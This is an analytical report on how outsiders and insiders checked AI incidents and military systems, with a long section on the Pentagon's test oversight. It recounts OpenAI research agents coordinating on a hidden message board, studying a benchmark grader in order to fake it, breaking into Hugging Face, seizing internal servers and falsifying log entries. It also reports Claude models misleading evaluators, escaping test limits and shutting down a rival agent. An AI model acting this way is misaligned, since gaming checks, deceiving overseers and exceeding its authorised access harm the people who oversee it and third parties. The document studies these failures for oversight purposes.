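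They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The agents were supposed to work alone, but a few handed out assignments, and one sent perhaps a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, although their chains of thought show that they recognised it as outside their task.

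OpenAI's first account of the motive, in July, was that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. After reconstructing about 17,600 of the agents' actions, Hugging Face's investigators also believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

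Wijk and colleagues disagreed. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had found the flag through the specified flaw. No agent can do that on a task with no solution, so they needed to know how the scorer worked in order to fake it. They went to Hugging Face mainly because records of other ExploitGym runs there might show how it worked.

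The outsiders' explanation seems better because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going for days, which the theft theory does not. Hugging Face's evidence fits both explanations. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions from this test and a related one, which would have interested an agent studying the scorer as much as one looking for answers. Hugging Face also had logs of the agents' actions but not their chains of thought.

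OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the outsiders' report, partly agrees with it. It accepts that most agents already had the correct flag and were reasoning about the grader, but still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The accompanying technical report describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solution. Agents that already had the flag had nothing to gain from doing so, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got its flag and they could have simply submitted it. OpenAI had drawn on the outsiders' work, so where the two accounts agree, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

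The agents' goal affects what a developer should do next. If the agents had only been trying to get answers, OpenAI could have removed most of the incentive to cheat by keeping the answers out of reach. But agents that study a checker to fool it might do the same to other checkers, including those a developer relies on for safety. Somewhat reassuringly, the investigators found that this deception was almost always aimed at the automated scorer, with little aimed at people.

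The reports also differ on the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors see a different record from the one Wijk and colleagues received.

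### How far can the outsiders' account be trusted?

The investigators openly describe the weaknesses of their work. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI looked harder and found six, and when it repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, it could trace a quarter. This means the investigators had perhaps a quarter to a third of the evidence during their first two visits. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a much broader search. The final set covers a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board during the attack.

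That history is a reason to be careful with any short outside investigation. The original plan was a single two-day visit, and a report written then would have rested on a small, unrepresentative selection. Even after the second visit, the investigators were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. Some misunderstandings lasted until the third visit, when they learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

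A more awkward limitation is that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These AI analysts left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident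 that they would have noticed.

This weakens some findings more than others. The number of messages comes fairly directly from the records. The account of the motive depends on interpretation, but OpenAI's own investigation supports it. Using its own staff and data, the company also concluded that the agents had their flags early and were preoccupied with the grader. The stories of agents organising one another deserve the most caution, because the investigators suspect that their analysts exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

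Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from calling in outsiders after an accident, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

The outside evaluators' remit did not let them examine what happened in May, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or how well OpenAI had responded. The most embarrassing facts, that staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, appear in OpenAI's own report, and it deserves credit for publishing them. It also disclosed something nobody outside could have known, that cheating by probing the surrounding computer systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The evaluators did not check OpenAI's claim that the settings it uses in its products can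 cut attacks on infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

A company's opinion that its model is safe is harder to judge before an accident than after one, when everyone knows there was a danger to find. Anthropic has published several risk reports, and METR has reviewed them with access to unpublished material.

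The first was a trial run in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025). It put the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

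METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the report's conclusion and the first of its three supporting claims, and mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was that a model might act on bad aims almost by instinct, without spelling them out in the chain of thought, where Anthropic would look for them. Anthropic also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable than it is. METR rejected this argument because such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

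The review also changed the report before the public saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant, including a few new ones. METR mentioned the earlier count only in a footnote.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was less confident in the tests of the model's behaviour, because a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR had seen some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that there was more.

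The harshest review came from METR in May 2026 and covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI might automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that tends to produce badly calibrated answers. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one person's blank answer as a "no". METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

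METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field. In the March review, METR similarly wrote that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

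A clean public record is a good reason to think a model safe, but it doesn't exist yet when a company has to decide whether to release the model. It also can't help assess models that companies use only in-house, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 June, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same day, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents inside OpenAI were gaining administrator control of the package server.

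METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document from August 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the method in its 20 October review of the section on misaligned behaviour, but accepted that the risk was low.

The other review, dated 5 November, returned to automated research. In August Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR staff studied the question inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*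 (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports these estimates. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build better AI.

The two estimates are closer than they look. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to more than 1.5 times its old level, and Anthropic's "not yet twice" could still be right. According to Mowshowitz, the company's September estimate, for a newer model, was at least 1.5. METR's team had underestimated the acceleration, which they had not expected to be substantial. They tested the insiders' belief and asked what followed from it. Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

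Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed a large part of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

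### Looking across companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a first attempt to examine several companies together, since a reviewer who sees one company at a time cannot tell whether a problem is common. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it hard to shut down. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary, METR analysed 44 documented incidents and found cheating in 16% of the successes on hard tasks.

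METR published this on 19 May, a week after the first note appeared on OpenAI's package server and seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The warning was good, because agents did set up an unauthorised operation, which collapsed within days once people noticed it. But METR had studied the models of February and March and did not predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate. The warning changed too little, as OpenAI had taken part in the exercise and still did not recognise what its staff saw in June. METR staff have also tested the companies' internal monitoring of their agents, spending three weeks at Anthropic and, with a Redwood researcher, three weeks at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both.

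The UK AI Security Institute tested models on long hacking exercises and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models were increasingly able to sustain complex, many-step operations. OpenAI cited this result in its July statement and added that the attack on Hugging Face implied these abilities carry over to real systems. The institute had measured what the models could do when a tester asked them to, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The surprise was that they used their abilities against somebody, which even an accurate test of ability can do little to predict.

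Rival companies can also act as outside evaluators. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and each published its half of the results as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced false statements but made the models less useful. A competitor has the skill to find faults and no reason to hide them, though it does have a reason to exaggerate them. Neither company seems to have done so, perhaps because each knew that the other was also writing a report.

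### What the companies found themselves

Some of the year's most important judgements came from insiders. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after its own tests. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Giving up a release is expensive, and no outsider had publicly demanded it. But a month earlier, OpenAI had announced stricter alignment requirements in response to the attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of its coming Astra model, so outsiders may have had some indirect influence.

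In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", though it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. The Japanese trade site ITmedia traces the change to Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 (*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*). Under deliberately extreme conditions, the model misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get round the limits of the test environment and shut down an agent that was competing with it for resources. METR had agreed with the "very low" rating in March, for an older model, so there is no sign here that an outside evaluator pushed a reluctant Anthropic to a worse rating.

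The same report found that Anthropic had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The report also described a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

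Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but that they had not tried to conceal anything.

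Anthropic had trouble settling on this explanation. Mowshowitz quotes a letter it wrote to Congress calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a position the company later walked back. Both factors were present, and a company has an interest in stressing the one that is easier to fix. In September Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate the four incidents independently. The Blaze's opinion piece *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objected that METR's staff had too many personal and ideological ties to Anthropic to be independent.

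David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough (Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). The same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, the dispute may make staff more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators, who depend heavily on such conversations. Wijk and colleagues, for example, had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

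### Who noticed first

Companies were the first to notice most of the incidents in the table below, as one would expect when most of the evidence was on their own computers. The exception was the one attack that reached someone else's computers. Outsiders could detect an incident only if it affected them or a company gave them access, and the table omits incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed.

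OpenAI's automatic alerts worked within a day on 27 June and 19 July. The long delays came between the first sighting and someone understanding what it meant.

| Incident | Who noticed first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents set up a message board, from 12 May | An internal team at OpenAI | About two weeks, but ten weeks until OpenAI understood its importance |
| Agents took control of OpenAI's package server, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring | One day to the first alert, nine to recognise the takeover |
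| Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Hugging Face | Two days to shut them out, nine until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |
| Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | Same day |
| Gap in Anthropic's safety classifiers, disclosed in August | Anthropic | Eleven months |

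## How does the Pentagon check its own AI?

OpenAI trained the agents, tested them and responded to the alarms itself. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, splits this work among many offices, and Congress has its own auditors. Most of these checks are older than modern AI. This section uses a hypothetical new drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles by itself to show how they fit together.

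### From the factory to the auditors

| Check | Who does it | Answers to | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | The manufacturer, with the service's programme office | Company management and the service | Delivery of a product that fails the contract |
| Service's operational tests | A test agency in each service | The head of the service | Nothing directly, though a failure makes further purchases hard to defend |
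| Independent review of operational tests | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Secretary of Defense and Congress | A major weapon's operational test, if the plan is poor |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Secretary of Defense | Development or fielding of some autonomous weapons |
| Legal weapons review | Military lawyers | Service leadership | Purchase or fielding of an unlawful weapon |
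| Internal audit | The department's inspector general | Secretary of Defense and Congress | Nothing |
| External audit | GAO | Congress | Nothing |

The manufacturer and the programme office both want the drone finished, and they mainly test whether it meets the contract. The service's test agency then runs the operational tests. It is separate from the programme office, but both answer to the head of the service. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's test centre had enough influence to get faults fixed, according to *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

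The department also tends to involve testers late. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on its test policies. For most weapons spending, those policies largely left out involving testers early. The department accepted seven of the recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

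The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, mostly reviews tests that the services run. The director's staff check that the services design each test properly, carry it out as planned and draw conclusions that the data support. By law, a major weapon can't begin its operational test until the director approves the plan, and it can't go into full production until the director has reported on the results. The defense secretary can still buy a weapon that gets a bad report, but Congress also sees the report.

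Our drone also needs a senior review under Directive 3000.09, a 2012 department policy that officials rewrote in 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Senior officials have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

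The directive bans no weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need the review, and neither do some missile defences supervised by an operator. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't a weapon, such as Maven, the Pentagon's system for detecting objects in images and video, even though officers use its output to decide what to bomb. Whether a system is reviewed therefore depends heavily on definitions, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap.

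Military lawyers review the drone separately. They ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether any treaty prohibits it. They consider its intended use in general, since commanders and their legal advisers judge particular strikes later. The department rarely publishes their opinions. The lawyers also work for the department, and its leadership can dismiss their chiefs. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

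Lawyers now have less time to review some weapons. In a November 2026 memo on weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth told them to finish their reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to a department release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Safety officials are not to repeat a review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Any official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force, which makes refusing more work than before. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he soon issued a corrected copy of the memo. Reusing old reviews saves time and seems harmless for a gun, but with AI, somebody has to decide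 whether each software update is a material change.

The DoD inspector general investigates waste, abuse and poor management from inside the department. The secretary can block an audit on national security grounds, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025 along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies. Two months earlier, the inspector general had evaluated the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI. Some of the office's founding documents were still drafts, so other parts of the department were unclear about its responsibilities.

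Everyone in the table except GAO is an insider or, like the test director and the inspector general, partly one.

### Why Congress created a test office

Until 1983 the services largely judged their own weapons. Members of Congress wrote in their letter that the new testing office was created because of scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that failed tests. The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead mentions the Bradley, an armoured infantry carrier. The Army was far into developing the Bradley before it had a full test programme, and the vehicle could not meet its requirements for weight, water operations or the number of soldiers it could carry.

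A service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon is a poor judge of whether to abandon it. Congress therefore put the director outside the services, with direct access to the secretary, and required reports to Congress with an unclassified version. LaPlante said the services are more careful because journalists cover the office's annual report and Congress then takes notice. The office is about as likely as an insider to see a fault and almost as likely as an outsider to report it.

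Even when the office was much larger than it is now, its oversight did not guarantee that systems would work. For example, the system that lets the crew of the KC-46 tanker see what they are refuelling did not work as intended and needed a substantial redesign.

### The cuts of May 2025

Congress can protect an office's duties more easily than its staff. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. In the memo that contains the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that the office had redundant functions that no law required, that these slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

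Press reports indicate that the Pentagon's testing office was cut from 94 people to 46. The figure of 94 came from a defence official and included 82 civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The figure of 46 consists of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and a senior executive, though the memo can also be read as including the executive among the 30 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO counted only civilian posts and found a drop from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. By either count the office lost at least half its staff. It had also relied on 100 to 200 contractors.

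Cutting contractors probably accounts for most of the savings, because the 96 civilian posts would save only about $24 million a year even at $250,000 a post. Much of the remaining money had gone to specialists such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the department's raw test data.

There was a reasonable case for shrinking the office. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said that its scope had grown over the years, that it was burdensome as well as valuable, and that scaling it back might make sense. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, acknowledged that it did many things no statute mentioned, such as promoting new testing techniques. But he expected an office this small to fail at its mission. He suspected that the aim of the cuts was to get projects like the Golden Dome missile defence system into service quickly, with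 fewer testers to find failures.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and had trouble getting test data for about two months after the contracts stopped. Land warfare went from 19 civilian posts to 4, and the cyber programme from 10 to 5, according to GAO. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts, mostly in cyber and space. One of the two directorates it had abolished outright covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times.

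The number of weapons on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts explain only part of the fall, because some weapons had finished testing, been merged or been cancelled. The office removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. One programme that left the list was the Army's new long-range assault aircraft, meant to augment or replace some Black Hawk helicopters, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Senator Warren.

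The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track for building prototypes or fielding new equipment within five years. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The cuts don't fully explain the gap, because the law does not explicitly make the office responsible for these programmes. Action officers feared that the services might choose the fast track to avoid operational tests. An AI weapon that begins as a prototype could easily take this route, and it might then reach troops without the director ever seeing a test plan.

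GAO's warning that faults may go undocumented rests mainly on what the action officers told its auditors. The officers know the work best, but they had just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to want them back. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed. This is weak reassurance because the cuts were so recent and the people who would have documented such a fault had left.

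Congress has pushed back, with little effect so far. It required the department to request enough money for the director's duties, and told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not reported by May 2026. According to the members' letter, the department had taken all the office's unclassified annual reports off its website by the end of July. Journalists, independent researchers and allied governments had relied on those reports to learn how American weapons performed.

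### Ten AI projects

The test office deals with weapons of every kind. For AI, the department has principles it calls "responsible AI", which a 2021 memo summarises in six tenets. The tenets include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* assessed how well the department was applying them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

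GAO asked ten parts of the department, including all the main services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies, to answer questions about one AI project each. The projects included AI agents and software that recognises targets. In six of the ten, officials had identified risks in using the system in operations. A careful look at a system such as target recognition software ought to find some risk, so the four projects whose officials had identified none may be the greater worry.

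In four cases, officials said the system's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no requirement matched them. This matters because testers check a system against its requirements. If the requirements don't include a way for an operator to switch a system off, the system can pass every test without one.

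Officials on seven projects said that someone would keep monitoring the system's output after deployment, while officials on the other three did not know whether anyone would. Monitoring is the only check in this list that would catch a system that worked in tests but failed later, for example because it had learned to recognise tanks in a desert and was then used in a forest.

We can't tell from these numbers how common the problems are. The department knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought there were more, and GAO warned that the ten it studied were not a representative sample. Officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, so it describes practice before the push for speed began in January 2026. GAO relied on officials' accounts of their own projects and did not test the systems. But the officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate their projects' faults, so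 their admissions are probably sound.

Some of the answers suggest that insiders cannot see everything. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A military that buys a commercial model may know little more about how it works internally than an academic who rents access to it. The Marine Corps reported that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems.

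The AI office's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help with this work, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill more during a restructuring. A council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials in four parts of the department ran into difficulties that they thought the council could have helped with. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, according to Military Times. The department agreed with GAO that it should give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

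The division also works under pressure from above. Its task is to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust in it, so it both promotes AI and checks it. In August 2025 the department moved the AI office down a level, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Five months later Hegseth put the same under secretary in charge of a board that removes obstacles to AI.

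### New models within 30 days

The Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued on 9 January, calls for the military to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

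The board can't abolish the test director's legal duties, the inspector general or GAO, because they are all established by statute. Directive 3000.09 and much of the detailed guidance on testing are only department policy. On its face, the board's power could extend to the directive, although the strategy doesn't mention it. The reviews that can stop an autonomous weapon before it is used are therefore easier to remove than the audits that can only criticise it afterwards.

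The case for speed is serious. A single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, according to an article in War on the Rocks, while frontier models change every few months, so a model is out of date by the time it is authorised. Hegseth argued that newer models are also more robust. If he is right, delay leaves soldiers with weaker and less reliable tools. An adversary that adopts AI faster could win battles in the meantime. The article, which is mostly critical, calls the removal of non-statutory barriers "long overdue".

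Its main criticism is that the department has removed barriers to new models without developing ways to test them. The test office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The Responsible AI Division began to develop clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026 but then lost staff. In practice the department relies on the suppliers' own benchmarks, so the military's knowledge of its AI depends mainly on what this report classifies as first-party assessment.

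Thirty days is also short, given that METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on a single question about its models. Developers test their models before release, so the military doesn't start from nothing, but those tests are unlikely to show how a model performs when it ranks targets for a particular command.

Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but nobody outside the programme can tell.

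Critics also dispute that the department must choose between testing and speed. Soldiers avoid tools they don't trust, so a model that arrives in 30 days without a record of its failures may sit unused. GAO makes a similar argument, and the department itself adopted responsible AI because it believed this would speed up adoption. The department also missed the strategy's July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, which gives the critics some support.

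Some checks are being added even as others disappear. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the department to develop standard test methods and a reserve of outside technical experts, but the memorandum set aside no money for them and put no office in charge of assurance. In September the department began requiring human approval of AI-written changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

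The strategy also removes a check that suppliers provided. AI companies usually restrict what customers may do with their products, but Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic had insisted on limits for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. There are good reasons not to let a private company decide how an army may fight, but under the new contracts only the department judges what is lawful and safe, and it now has fewer people to do so.

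## When outsiders contradicted a military, who was right?

The Pentagon's routine checks mostly deal with weapons before they are used in combat. During a war, the armed forces also report on how well their weapons worked and whom they killed, and outsiders have often disputed these reports. In some older disputes, later evidence shows which side was closer to the truth.

### Patriots against Scuds, 1991

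In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used Patriot air defence missiles against the Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, that Patriots had engaged 42 Scuds and intercepted 41. After the war the Army claimed success against about 80% of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel, and in April 1992 it cut these figures to 70% and 40%. An Army general told Congress that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky.

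Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once advised the head of the US Navy, thought even the lower figures were far too high. In *Lessons of the Gulf War Experience with Patriot* (1991), he explained how an honest observer could mistake a miss for a hit. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to extend their range, and the modified missiles tended to break up as they fell back through the atmosphere. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with metal fragments, so it could tear up an empty fuel tank in a bright flash while the warhead carried on towards the city. After the article was published, government security investigators told Postol that it contained secret information, but he said he had used only public sources.

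Postol and his colleague George Lewis then collected television footage of Patriots firing at Scuds and examined it frame by frame. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) describes many clips in which the Patriot exploded well away from the Scud, or the Scud's warhead exploded on the ground afterwards. Postol told Congress that the Patriot's success rate could be well below 10% and was possibly zero.

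Raytheon and other critics answered that television footage was too crude to judge the Patriot's performance. A camera takes about 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at around 1,700 metres a second covers nearly 60 metres between frames, so a single clip can't show exactly how close a Patriot came. But it can still show a warhead exploding on the ground, which means the intercept failed. A panel of physicists led by Jeremiah Sullivan reviewed the argument in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999) and found the main criticisms of the video method unsound.

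GAO, which had access to the Army's records, published its assessment in September 1992 under the subtitle "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed". The Army had often inferred a kill from the absence of damage on the ground, although its searches for damage were patchy. The Army was highly confident of a kill in only about a quarter of the engagements. GAO found the strongest evidence, such as a recovered Scud with holes from Patriot fragments, for about 9% of all engagements. In the other high-confidence cases, radar showed that a Patriot had come close to the Scud but couldn't show what happened to the warhead.

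The 9% is the share of engagements for which good proof of a hit survived, though people often quote it as the Patriot's hit rate. With roughly 45 engagements, it comes to about four Scuds. The true number could be higher and is unlikely to be zero, so Postol's lowest estimate was probably too low, but the Army's claims were much less accurate than his. The Army had no measurements of its own to support 70%, let alone 41 out of 42.

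In one engagement the insiders' records did explain a failure completely. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there never fired. GAO traced the failure to the system's clock, which counted time in tenths of a second. The computer stored 0.1 in 24 binary digits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

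3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

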